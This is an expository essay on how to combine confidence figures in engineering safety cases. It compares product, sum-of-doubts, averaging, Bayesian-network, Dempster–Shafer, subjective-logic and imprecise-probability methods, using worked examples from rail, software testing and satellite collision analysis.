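When the conclusion needs all the claims, the sum of the doubts limits the chance of a false one, as in the worked case about H1 and H2, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. So

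confidence that all the claims are true ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

where each d is the doubt about one claim, and the limit is 0 if the doubts add up to more than 1. This is a Fréchet bound. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out how far a joint probability can vary when only the separate probabilities are known. Adams and Levine state the same result as a theorem about logic, that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

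The limit can be reached, as in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. We can be 99.9 per cent confident that any given ticket will lose, which leaves a doubt of 0.001 for each. The thousand doubts add up to 1, and the claim that every ticket will lose is certainly false.

The upper Fréchet bound is the probability of the least likely claim, because the claims cannot all be true more often than that one is. In the example, the probability that all three hold is therefore between 0.55 and 0.8, so any figure in the table greater than 0.8 must be the probability of something else.

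The conditional chain is exact whatever the dependence, because it keeps the conditional probabilities that Nešić and colleagues simplify away:

c₁ × P(c₂ | c₁) × P(c₃ | c₁ and c₂)

In the example, learning that the first claim is true raises confidence in the second from 0.85 to 0.89, and learning that both are true raises confidence in the third from 0.8 to 0.95. Multiplying the confidence in the first claim by these two raised figures gives 0.761. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this chain calculation when each claim depends on the success of the ones before it, as when a company must detect an attack, revise its safety case and then withdraw an AI system. If the assessor has already estimated each figure assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, multiplying those figures gives the exact result.

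### Twenty hazards at 95 per cent

The gap between the rules widens as the number of claims grows. In a safety case with 20 hazards and 95 per cent confidence in the claim about each one, the product is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The 20 doubts of 0.05 add up to 1, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. The average is 0.95.

The product estimates the chance that all 20 claims are true, but the real chance could be anything from 0 to 0.95, depending on how the doubts are related. It is 0 if the assessor knows that exactly one of the 20 analyses is wrong but not which. It is 0.95 if all the doubt comes from a single source, such as one requirements document, so that the claims are either all true or all false. If half of each 5 per cent doubt comes from a shared document and the rest is independent, the chance is about 0.58.

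The expected number of false claims in each of these cases is 20 × 0.05, or one. Dependence affects only how likely the false claims are to occur together.

The average of 0.95 is the chance that the claim for a hazard picked at random from the list is true. This hardly helps in deciding whether the system is safe, because one uncontrolled hazard can cause an accident. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence that all 20 claims are true without knowing how they are related, the assessor would need 99.75 per cent confidence in each.

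Bloomfield and Rushby answer critics of averaging by saying that an assessor must accept every claim as true before calculating anything. But 20 claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, could all pass that check.

### When an average is a probability of safety

An average is the right calculation when the claims concern separate circumstances and exactly one of them will occur. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the probabilities of the three circumstances, the law of total probability gives

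P(safe) = w₁ × P(safe | circumstance 1) + w₂ × P(safe | circumstance 2) + w₃ × P(safe | circumstance 3)

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a system that has two hazards. They split the argument into three cases, which are Hazard 1 alone, Hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both at once. They assign 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk to these cases and have 90, 95 and 80 per cent confidence in the claims about them. The weighted average is

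0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 90.5 per cent

They present this figure as confidence in the conclusion. But it is higher than the 80 per cent for the weakest claim, so it cannot be the chance that all three claims hold. That chance is between 65 and 80 per cent, and is 68.4 per cent if the claims are independent.

The 90.5 per cent average is the chance that the system copes if something goes wrong on the next journey, given probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for the three cases. Over years of service, though, a train will probably meet all three cases, and it is acceptably safe only if it can deal with each. An author who uses the average for a top claim about the whole life of a system has replaced the claim that every hazard is under control with the claim that the next one probably will be.

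Another problem is that Bloomfield and Rushby let the weights stand for shares of the risk as well as shares of the assessor's concern. Risk normally includes how much harm an accident would do. Weighting by risk gives the expected share of the risk that the design removes, which is useful but is not a degree of belief that the system is safe.

### Several ways to establish the same thing

Suppose a developer has to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run but that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95 per cent confidence. The developer then adds static analysis, which gives 90 per cent on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby picture the doubt about the conclusion as an area made up of all the scenarios in which it is false, with each kind of evidence eliminating part of the area. If the two kinds are independent, static analysis eliminates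 90 per cent of whatever testing has left. The remaining doubt is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent

so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. This is the product of doubts. It has the same form as the calculation for two interlocks, where the doors open only if both locks fail.

If the two methods overlap more than independence would imply, the figure is too high. In the extreme case, static analysis finds only problems that testing would have found, and confidence stays at 95 per cent, the maximum of the two. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the maximum as a cautious fallback for an assessor who cannot defend independence, but they see no other use for an argument whose support is nested like this. The choice matters most when the evidence is weak. For two claims with 49 per cent confidence each, the product of doubts gives 74 per cent, but the chance that at least one is true could be anywhere from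 49 per cent if they overlap completely to 98 per cent if they do not overlap at all.

Independence between the two methods is not quite enough to justify multiplying the doubts. Doing so treats each confidence figure as the share of doubt that the evidence removes, but an assessor's confidence normally also includes what they believed before seeing the evidence. The product therefore counts that earlier belief twice.

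Suppose the assessor was already 80 per cent confident that the program had no unreachable code, or odds of 4 to 1. Testing alone would raise this to 95 per cent, or 19 to 1, and static analysis alone would raise it to 90 per cent, or 9 to 1. Testing therefore multiplies the odds by 4.75 and static analysis by 2.25. If the two results are conditionally independent given the truth about the code, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by both factors, which gives 42.75 to 1, or 97.7 per cent. This leaves a doubt of 2.3 per cent, more than four times the 0.5 per cent obtained by multiplying the separate doubts of 5 and 10 per cent.

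### Multiplying by the sideclaim

Each of these formulas leaves out the sideclaim, which for the two hazards is that the three cases are separate and cover every possibility, and for testing and static analysis is that the two methods are different enough. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence from the claims, then multiply the result by confidence in the sideclaim.

The step needs both the claims and the sideclaim to be true. The sideclaim is expected usually to have no bearing on whether the claims are true, so the two confidences can be multiplied. With 99 per cent confidence in the sideclaim, the 90.5 per cent confidence for the two hazards falls to 89.6 per cent. Low confidence in the sideclaim therefore lowers the result directly, even in a step that otherwise uses an average.

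The multiplication gives no credit for the possibility that the conclusion is true although the sideclaim is false. That makes sense if the sideclaim is that the hazard list is complete, since the claims about listed hazards offer no protection against a missing one. It makes less sense for a sideclaim about diversity. With 90 per cent confidence that testing and static analysis are diverse enough, Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the 99.5 per cent to 89.5 per cent, and comment that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But testing alone gave 95 per cent, and discovering that static analysis has the same blind spots would not make the tests any worse. If confidence in that event goes back to 95 per cent, the overall figure is

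0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 99.05 per cent

The 89.5 per cent is a valid lower limit, but a developer who took it as an estimate would throw away good evidence.

### Separate arguments with shared assumptions

Safety engineers often build a case from two complete lines of argument, called "legs". A British defence standard, 00-55, suggested one leg based on logical proof and another on statistical testing, and the software in the Sizewell B reactor's protection system also had a two-legged argument. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much a second leg adds by splitting the doubt in each leg into doubt about its evidence and doubt about its assumptions.

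In a testing leg, a long run without failures might give 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001, assuming the tests resemble real demands. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident in this assumption and treats the claim as false when the assumption is false, the total doubt is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01, or about 2 per cent. Further tests can reduce only the first term, but a second leg is a way to reduce the second, which comes from doubt about the assumption.

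Bloomfield and Littlewood work through a case with two similar legs. Each has a 90 per cent chance that its assumptions are true and, if they are, gives 90 per cent confidence in the claim. One leg alone gives 81 per cent. For two legs, they treat the claim as false if both sets of assumptions fail, and otherwise give it the 90 per cent that one valid leg would earn. The result depends on how likely the assumptions are to fail together:

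| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0 (they never fail together) | 90% |

Multiplying the doubts would give a confidence of 1 − 0.19 × 0.19, or 96.4 per cent. To justify that figure, an assessor would have to show that the doubts about the evidence are independent of each other, and that the doubts about the assumptions are too.

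Testing combines better with a proof than with a second set of tests. If a formal specification captures what the engineers require, a successful proof makes the claim certain, so 90 per cent confidence in the specification gives 90 per cent confidence in the claim from the proof leg alone. Adding the testing leg raises that confidence to 98.1 per cent, but again only if the two legs' assumptions are independent.

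Bloomfield and Littlewood think that assessors can rarely believe the supporting claims are independent. If the tests turn out not to resemble real use, then the engineers misunderstood the system's environment, and the formal specification may contain the same misunderstanding. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists had been overconfident about their accuracy for more than a century, even though many separate groups were checking one another's work.

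Safety case writers might instead choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider this more promising for arguments than for software, because people may understand the weak points of an argument better than those of a program. They expect it to cost more, since each leg would have to rely on weaker assumptions and need stronger evidence to make up for them.

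### A network for software testing

When claims depend on one another in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend drawing a Bayesian network for that step of the argument. Their example comes from Rushby's *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015). A team writes a specification and derives from it both the software and a test oracle, which decides whether each test output is right. An error in the specification can therefore cause faults in both the software and the oracle used to check it.

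The network has five nodes:

- **Specification.** It is correct with probability 99 per cent.
- **Testability.** Reviewers judge how well tests based on the specification could reveal whether it is right. They rate 95 per cent of correct specifications as highly testable, and 20 per cent of incorrect ones.
- **Software.** It is correct with probability 99 per cent if the specification is correct and 50 per cent if it is not.
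- **Oracle.** With a correct specification, it is correct with probability 99 per cent if testability is high and 70 per cent if it is low. With an incorrect specification, these values fall to 2 and 1 per cent.
- **Test result.** Correct software always passes with a correct oracle and passes half the time with a bad one. Incorrect software passes 5 per cent of the time with a correct oracle. With a bad oracle, the published table says 30 per cent.

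Bloomfield and Rushby report that incorrect software passes its tests 33.07 per cent of the time. This follows from the other probabilities only if the last value in their table is about 86 per cent. The table gives 30 per cent, which would mean that incorrect software passes 13.7 per cent of the time. All their other results agree with 86 per cent, so the error seems to be in the table, which also appears in Rushby's earlier paper.

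Out of 10,000 projects in this model, 149 produce incorrect software, and 49 of these pass. The oracle is bad in about 44 of the 49. Only 3.4 per cent of all projects have a bad oracle, but 35 per cent of those with incorrect software do, because a wrong specification often makes both wrong. An assessor who treated the oracle and the software as independent would calculate that incorrect software passes about 8 per cent of the time, when the true figure in the model is about 33 per cent.

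Passing the tests raises confidence in the software from 98.5 to 99.49 per cent. A program that fails still has a 59 per cent chance of being correct, because the tests reject 145 correct programs and only 100 incorrect ones.

The oracle is hard to inspect directly, so Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing only software whose specification the reviewers have rated as highly testable. The share of incorrect programs that pass then falls from 33.07 to 13.33 per cent, and confidence after a pass rises to 99.85 per cent. (With 30 per cent in the table, the share would fall from 13.7 to 7.6 per cent.) They do not mention that the rule also excludes 575 of the 10,000 projects before testing, 530 of which have correct software.

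They suggest that similar reasoning may underlie parts of DO-178C, the aviation standard, which requires developers of the most critical software to check that each low-level requirement can be verified. Rushby admits that the probabilities were "plucked from the air". He values such a network for trying out changes and seeing which matter, and here the oracle turns out to be the weak point.

For comparison, Bloomfield and Rushby assess the same argument without a network. They average their confidence that the specification is correct (99 per cent), that the oracle is correct (92 per cent) and that the software passed its tests (97 per cent), which gives 96 per cent. But the argument needs all three claims to be true, and averaging suits alternatives of which only one will occur. The chance that all three are true is 88 per cent if they are independent, and at most 92 per cent however they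 depend on one another.

### Adding verification to testing

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) had already analysed a larger network with two legs. The testing leg depends on an oracle, and the verification leg is a formal proof that the software meets its specification. They derived an algebraic formula with 12 parameters so that they could see which beliefs mattered. They pessimistically assumed that any software passes every test if the oracle is wrong, and passes verification if the specification is wrong.

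One example concerns the claim that a system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than 0.001. The specification and the oracle each have an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and there is a 70 per cent chance that both are, compared with 64 per cent if they were independent. Successful verification alone leaves 12 per cent doubt about the claim, and 4,602 failure-free tests alone leave 7.4 per cent. Together they leave 6.2 per cent. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would give 0.9 per cent, about a seventh of that figure.

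Littlewood and Wright report a much larger gain in another example, where each leg alone leaves 12 per cent doubt and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. They describe the correctness of the specification and the oracle as positively related here too, but their probabilities make the oracle more likely to be correct when the specification is wrong (71 per cent) than when it is right (38 per cent). It is hard to see why a real project would have this pattern. With a positive relationship of the same strength, their formula gives about 9 per cent doubt, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two thirds.

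### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also used a computer search to find beliefs under which favourable evidence makes an assessor less confident. In one case, the assessor starts with 99.6 per cent confidence that the pfd is no higher than 0.001. The software then completes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8 per cent.

This happens because the test record is better than the assessor expects even from software built to a correct specification. The assessor believes that such software fails about once in 2,500 demands, which easily satisfies the claim but should produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. A bad oracle would explain why nobody saw any, so the probability that the oracle is bad rises from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent. A bad oracle also suggests a wrong specification, and the assessor believes that software built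 to a wrong specification fails on about a third of demands. Salako and Zhao's assessors lose confidence in a long clean record for much the same reason.

A second case concerns the combination of two legs that are each helpful alone. Confidence in the same claim is as follows:

| | No verification | Successful verification |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests | 99.96% | 96.7% |

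After the tests, learning that verification has also succeeded increases the doubt almost ninetyfold, from 0.04 to 3.3 per cent.

The assessor in this example thinks that only about 1 per cent of systems built to a correct specification are perfect, and that imperfect ones almost never pass verification against a correct specification. Verification therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding if the specification is correct, but is certain to succeed if the specification is wrong. When verification succeeds after the tests, the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.04 per cent to 3.7 per cent. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, so the clean tests offer little reassurance.

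Without the tests, verification still increases confidence overall. Most of the initial 20 per cent doubt is about unreliable software built to a correct specification, and verification rules out nearly all of it. The tests also rule it out, so when they come first, verification does little except raise suspicion about the specification. Littlewood and Wright give the tests a larger role in this result, because they weaken trust in the oracle and so in the specification. But in their own figures, the tests raise the probability of a wrong specification only from 0.034 to 0.042 per cent.

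They do not claim that real experts hold beliefs like these. They say that near-certainty about a specification's correctness seems unrealistic, and that their pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They also searched for a case in which adding failure-free tests to a successful verification lowers confidence, and found none. For the claim that the software is perfect, they can prove that no such case exists in their model, because perfect software passes every test.

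The second case also shows that it can be risky to use the maximum as a cautious fallback. Testing alone gives 99.96 per cent confidence, which is the maximum, and verification alone gives 96.6 per cent, but an assessor who has seen both results should be only 96.7 per cent confident. The Fréchet bounds hold for probabilities that all rest on the same evidence, but each of these figures comes from an assessment that ignores the other leg. Before combining them by any of the rules, the assessor has to work out what each result implies about the specification and the oracle, and revise the confidence in both legs accordingly.

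## Can a model separate disbelief from ignorance?

The calculations so far give each claim a single number, without showing how much evidence the number is based on. Suppose two assessors each have 50 per cent confidence that H2 occurs less than once in a million hours. One has read a thick file of test reports, half favourable and half unfavourable. The other has not opened the file. Engineers can fix or explain the problems in the unfavourable reports, while the second assessor only needs to read the file.

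A single probability cannot separate disbelief from ignorance, because confidence that a claim is true and confidence that it is false must add up to 1. An assessor who lowers confidence in a claim for lack of evidence automatically raises confidence that it is false. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to leave part of an assessor's belief uncommitted.

### Dempster–Shafer theory

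Arthur Dempster began this theory in 1967, and Glenn Shafer extended it in 1976. An assessor distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possible answers. For the bound on H2, the assessor can put mass on "holds", "fails" or "either", and does not split the mass on "either" between the other two.

These masses can come from doubt about a source. Suppose an assessor is 60 per cent sure that a test rig works. A clean result shows that the bound holds if the rig works, but shows nothing if it is broken. The assessor therefore puts 0.6 on "holds" and 0.4 on "either". An ordinary probability calculation would also need the chance that the bound holds when the rig is broken.

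The theory gives two figures for each claim. Belief is the mass that supports the claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the mass against it.

| Evidence about the bound on H2 | Holds | Fails | Either | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result from the doubtful rig | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Thick file of balanced reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unopened file | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

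Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and giving the product to whatever the two answers have in common. For example, the product of "holds" and "either" goes to "holds". "Holds" and "fails" contradict each other, so the rule discards their products and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose a separate analysis, which the assessor trusts at 70 per cent, agrees with the rig. The mass on "holds" is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and the other 0.12 stays on "either". Because the two sources don't conflict, the mass on "holds" equals one minus the product of the doubts, 1 − 0.4 × 0.3.

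Suppose that track tests put 0.9 on "holds" and 0.1 on "either", while a depot inspection puts 0.9 on "fails" and 0.1 on "either". The product of the two contradictory masses is 0.81. The remaining mass is 0.09 for "holds", 0.09 for "fails" and 0.01 for "either", which the rule rescales to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. The uncommitted mass is now about half of what each source had alone, although at least one of the sources must be badly wrong. The result alone does not show that the rule discarded 81 per cent of the mass.

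In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 per cent sure that it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Defenders of the rule reply that nobody should accept its result without checking how much the sources conflict. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* calls this trivially true but objects that no theory fixes in advance how much conflict is too much. The result also comes partly from the inputs. Each doctor has ruled out the other's diagnosis, and Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from two independent sources that ruled out the same diagnoses. If each doctor moves 1 percentage point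 of belief from the favoured diagnosis to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives 49 per cent each to meningitis and concussion and only 1.5 per cent to a tumour.

*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes two repairs. An analyst can move the conflicting mass to "either", which for the track tests and the depot inspection gives 0.09 for "holds", 0.09 for "fails" and 0.82 for "either". This shows that the evidence has not settled the question, but it also makes a serious contradiction look like a lack of evidence. Alternatively, the analyst can discount an unreliable source before combining. Halving the weight of the depot inspection gives 0.83 for "holds" and 0.08 for "fails". The answer then depends mainly on the discount, which the combination rule does not supply.

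### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic builds on the same idea. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1, namely belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. It also has a base rate a, the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. The opinion becomes a single probability when the base rate decides how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour:

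probability = b + a × u

With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the usual formulas are

b = r/(r + s + 2),  d = s/(r + s + 2),  u = 2/(r + s + 2)

If the thick file contains 50 reports of each kind, the opinion is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). The unopened file gives (0, 0, 1). With a base rate of 0.5, both opinions give a probability of 0.5. If the assessor lowers the base rate to 0.1, the probability falls only to 0.49 for the thick file but to 0.1 for the unopened one. The base rate acts as a prior, and it matters most when there is least evidence. The 2 in the formulas is also a choice, and a larger number would make uncertainty fall more slowly as reports accumulate.

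### Opinions in a safety argument

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015), an early attempt to use these ideas in safety cases, dropped the distinction between disbelief and ignorance. It took its definitions from Dempster–Shafer theory but set disbelief to zero for every claim, so uncertainty was 1 minus confidence. This made it possible to use ordinary Bayesian network software.

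In an example from Guiochet and colleagues, two items of evidence separately support a claim. Confidence is 0.8 in the first item and 0.9 in the step from it to the claim, and 0.7 in both the second item and its step. The items therefore contribute 0.72 and 0.49, which combine to 1 − 0.28 × 0.51, or 0.8572. Guiochet and colleagues then vary each input from 0 to 1 to find which affects the result most. Setting confidence in the first item to 0 lowers the result to 0.49, and setting it to 1 raises the result to 0.949. This helps find weak points, but a failed test and a test that nobody ran would both enter the model as zero confidence.

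Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, keep all three parts of an opinion from the evidence to the top claim. Each type of support has its own operation:

- **All claims needed.** The operation corresponds to "and".
- **Any claim enough.** The operation corresponds to "or".
- **Several sources for the same claim.** The opinions are fused. For independent sources, fusion amounts to adding up their observations.

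Each step of the argument also needs two opinions about its conclusion, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. In the worked example, the first is (0.95, 0, 0.05) and the second is (0, 1, 0). Herd and colleagues call this conservative. It treats every premise as necessary, whereas Nešić and colleagues let a false premise count neither for nor against the conclusion.

The example's top claim needs two subclaims. The first is that the designers have mitigated a hazard, and it has two supporting claims, one with evidence of (0.9, 0, 0.1) and one with no evidence at all. The second subclaim needs only one of two alternative safety measures to work, and the evidence for these is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The results are:

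| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subclaim (hazard mitigated) | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| One alternative measure works | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| The other alternative measure works | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Second subclaim (either measure enough) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Top claim | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The claim without evidence has no effect, because fusing an opinion with complete uncertainty leaves that opinion unchanged. A developer can see from the top row that more evidence could help a lot, since little of the missing belief is disbelief. Even perfect evidence, however, would raise belief in the top claim only to 0.86, because each step passes on at most 95 per cent.

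Some of the 0.74 belief in the top claim comes from an assumption about what to think without evidence, which the separate uncertainty figure was supposed to keep out of the belief figure. Multiplying the beliefs in the two subclaims together, and then by 0.95 for the last step, gives only 0.66. The other 0.08 comes from the operation for "and", which turns part of the uncertainty about each subclaim into belief so that the single probabilities of the two subclaims multiply correctly. The amount depends on the subclaims' base rates, which are the probabilities assumed without evidence. Base rates of 0.5 reproduce the published figures.

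Herd and colleagues test how much the top claim depends on an assumption in the argument. They label one test case "full uncertainty" but give it the values (0, 1, 0), which is total disbelief. An unchecked assumption should leave the top claim open rather than count against it the way an assumption known to be false should.

Fusion requires independent sources, but Herd and colleagues acknowledge that sources are often not independent in practice, as when several performance measures come from the same data. If two reports of (0.9, 0, 0.1) describe the same tests, fusing them as independent raises belief to 0.947 without any new evidence. Averaging them would keep belief at 0.9, but the analyst has to know that the reports share tests to choose averaging.

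### Updating an opinion during operation

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the same logic to a system in use. Their example is simulated software that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. Before operation, the detector found 2,334 cones in a test set and missed 106. They use the formulas to turn these counts into an opinion of (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008) on the claim about the detector's performance. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may be of poor quality, but they do not justify the amount numerically.

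This step confuses a frequency with a degree of confidence, which a hazard bound keeps separate. The 0.9558 is a frequency, roughly the share of cones that the detector finds. Confidence in a claim about that share depends on the claim. With a flat prior, the same counts give near certainty that the detector finds at least 90 per cent of cones, about 93 per cent confidence that it finds at least 95 per cent, and almost none that it finds at least 97 per cent. But the opinion would be the same for all three claims.

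During operation, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten good frames give an opinion of (0.83, 0, 0.17), and seven good frames with three violations give (0.58, 0.25, 0.17). The method fuses the new opinion with the existing one, then applies a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations.

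Herd, Heinemann and colleagues include the penalty because simple counting reacts slowly to violations. Ten in a row, added to the original test counts, would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.952. With the penalty, belief drops as soon as violations appear and then recovers slowly. In one simulated drive with violations, the opinion ended with less belief and less uncertainty. In a short night-time drive, much of the uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too few frames.

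A fast alarm makes sense for a safety monitor, but Herd, Heinemann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty departs from Bayes' rule, so the result is no longer a degree of belief given the whole record. A Bayesian model could also react quickly if it assigned some prior probability to a change in the road or the detector. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent. In traffic they rarely are, because a van that hides several cones in one window will often hide them in the next. Herd and colleagues plan to model this correlation.

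### Probabilities ranked by confidence

Subjective logic still requires exact numbers for belief and uncertainty. Brian Hill and Richard Bradley instead represent an assessor's state of mind by several nested sets of probability assignments. The assessor holds a judgement with a given level of confidence if it is true under every assignment in the set for that level. "Confidence" here is a ranking, such as low, medium and high, rather than a number between 0 and 1.

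For H2, the narrowest set might contain rates from 0.4 to 0.8 per million hours, the next from 0.2 to 2, and the widest from 0.1 to 5. Only the narrowest set lies entirely below one per million hours, so the assessor has low confidence in the judgement "less than once in a million hours". All three sets lie entirely below ten per million hours, so the assessor has high confidence in "less than ten times in a million hours".

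Which set to use depends on the stakes. If H2 only delays a train, a decision maker might rely on the narrowest set and accept the design. If H2 can kill a passenger, the decision maker should use the widest set and, under a cautious rule, plan for a rate of 5 per million. More evidence might shrink the widest set until the design becomes acceptable, even if the best estimate stays the same.

*Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti, 2023) applies this approach to earthquakes. Seismologists usually weight several models by expert judgement and average the results. Zanetti objects that experts who lack the evidence for a precise probability also lack it for precise weights. A new hazard map for Italy combined eleven models, whose estimates for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 ranged from about 3 to 17 a year, with a weighted average of about 5.7.

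The experts gave almost equal scores to their two favourite models, which estimated about 4.75 and 6.1 earthquakes a year. Zanetti would report both values, each with a range around it, instead of an average that might fall in the gap between them. He describes the panel as having "high confidence" in these two narrow ranges, but by his own definition a narrow set carries low confidence. This mistake doesn't undermine the idea of reporting both values, but a weighted list of the models would show the same two groups.

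Zanetti also asks experts to judge the final quantity directly, because they may not see how each part of a model affects it. This helps with a single hazard, but in a safety case with hundreds of claims, experts would have to judge a whole argument at once, which Ayoub and colleagues warned against.

### Strong belief from poor data

The complaint so far has been that a single probability hides ignorance, but it can also turn ignorance into confidence. Balch, Martin and Ferson found this in the calculations that satellite operators use to decide whether to steer away from a possible collision (*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, 2017).

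The operators estimate how far apart two objects will pass, spread probability around the estimate to allow for tracking errors, and add up the part that falls on a collision. Poor data spread the probability over such a large area that very little falls on the small region where the objects touch. Let R be the combined radius of the objects and S the standard deviation of the position error in each direction. Even when the best estimate is a direct hit, the calculated chance of collision is only

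1 − e^(−R²/(2S²))

If S is ten times R, this is 0.5 per cent, so the operator will always have at least 99.5 per cent confidence that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Worse tracking raises that minimum further, and Balch and colleagues say that errors of more than ten times the objects' size are normal.

Acting on very small probabilities helps, but an operator will still miss collisions if the error is large enough. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that an operator using this threshold would be warned of 91 per cent of head-on collisions when the error S is ten times the combined radius R, and 65 per cent when it is twenty times. Above about 34 times, the operator would be warned of none. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, that means no warning until the error falls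 below about 170 metres.

Their false confidence theorem generalizes the problem to methods that use data to spread probability smoothly over an unknown quantity. For any level of belief short of certainty, and any frequency short of always, there is some false claim to which such a method will give at least that much belief at least that often.

The proof takes a tiny interval around the true value. The claim that the value lies outside this interval is false, but it gets almost all the probability because the interval is so small. The theorem holds however much data there is, since one can always choose a smaller interval.

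Such claims can be trivial, like the claim that the rate of H2 differs from exactly 0.7312 per million hours. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) acknowledges that the theorem proves only that affected claims exist. But *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) points out that nontrivial claims can be affected too, and in the satellite case the affected claim is the one that matters.

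The danger is greatest when the range of values that would cause failure is small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose a door lock shakes loose only if the train vibrates within 1 hertz of the lock's natural frequency. If the measured difference between the two frequencies has a standard error of 40 hertz, a flat prior gives at least 98 per cent confidence that the lock is safe, whatever the measured value. For the bound on H2, however, a flat prior puts almost all the probability on rates above the limit, so poor data leave the assessor doubtful.

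Balch and colleagues propose a requirement that rules out false confidence, under which a method may give a false claim 99 per cent belief at most 1 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other level. To meet it, a method must be able to give low belief to both "collision" and "no collision" at the same time. One way is to draw a region around each satellite's estimated position that captures the true position 99.9 per cent of the time in repeated use. If the operator manoeuvres whenever the regions overlap, after allowing for the satellites' size, collisions will occur in at most 0.227 per cent of close approaches. Poor data enlarge the regions and make an overlap more likely, which gives the operator a reason to track the satellites again before using fuel.

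Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, trace the satellite problem to the prior. The calculation uses a flat prior for position, but the question is about distance. A ring around a satellite has more area the further out it is, so this prior strongly favours large distances. In one of their examples, the true distance between the satellites is 1.99 units, and they collide at anything under 2. With a measured distance of 5 and a standard error of 2.5, the Bayesian 90 per cent interval for the distance runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and excludes a collision. A classical method that works directly on distance gives 0 to 8.63.

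### The probabilist's reply

A Bayesian can accept the theorem but question what it measures. The theorem concerns how often a method gives high belief to a false claim, whereas an operator may want to know how many of the approaches rated 99.5 per cent safe end in a collision. These differ in the same way as the chance of an alarm given a bug and the chance of a bug given an alarm. If the prior matches how often satellites pass at each distance, the 99.5 per cent is right on average. But poor data barely change a prior, so any strong belief that remains after poor data must already have been in the prior, and the assessor has to justify that prior.

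The two assessors at 50 per cent are easier to deal with. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) gives the standard Bayesian position that people can hold personal probabilities even when nobody knows the objective ones. Ignorance then shows in how readily these personal probabilities change. Suppose two people start with a flat prior on how often a new kind of test passes. One has seen 50 passes and 50 failures, and the other has seen no results, so both give the next test a 0.5 probability of passing. If both then see ten passes, the first person's probability rises to 0.54 and the second's to 0.92.

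Herd, Heinemann and colleagues accept that ordinary probability can represent this distinction, since each opinion in subjective logic corresponds to a probability distribution over a rate. They prefer opinions because the uncertainty stays visible and is easier to carry through an argument. Rougier, in *Confidence in risk assessments*, extends the probabilist's idea to risk assessment in general. He defines an expert's confidence by her present beliefs about how her beliefs might change. The assessor with the unopened file should expect to move a long way from 50 per cent after reading it, without knowing in which direction.

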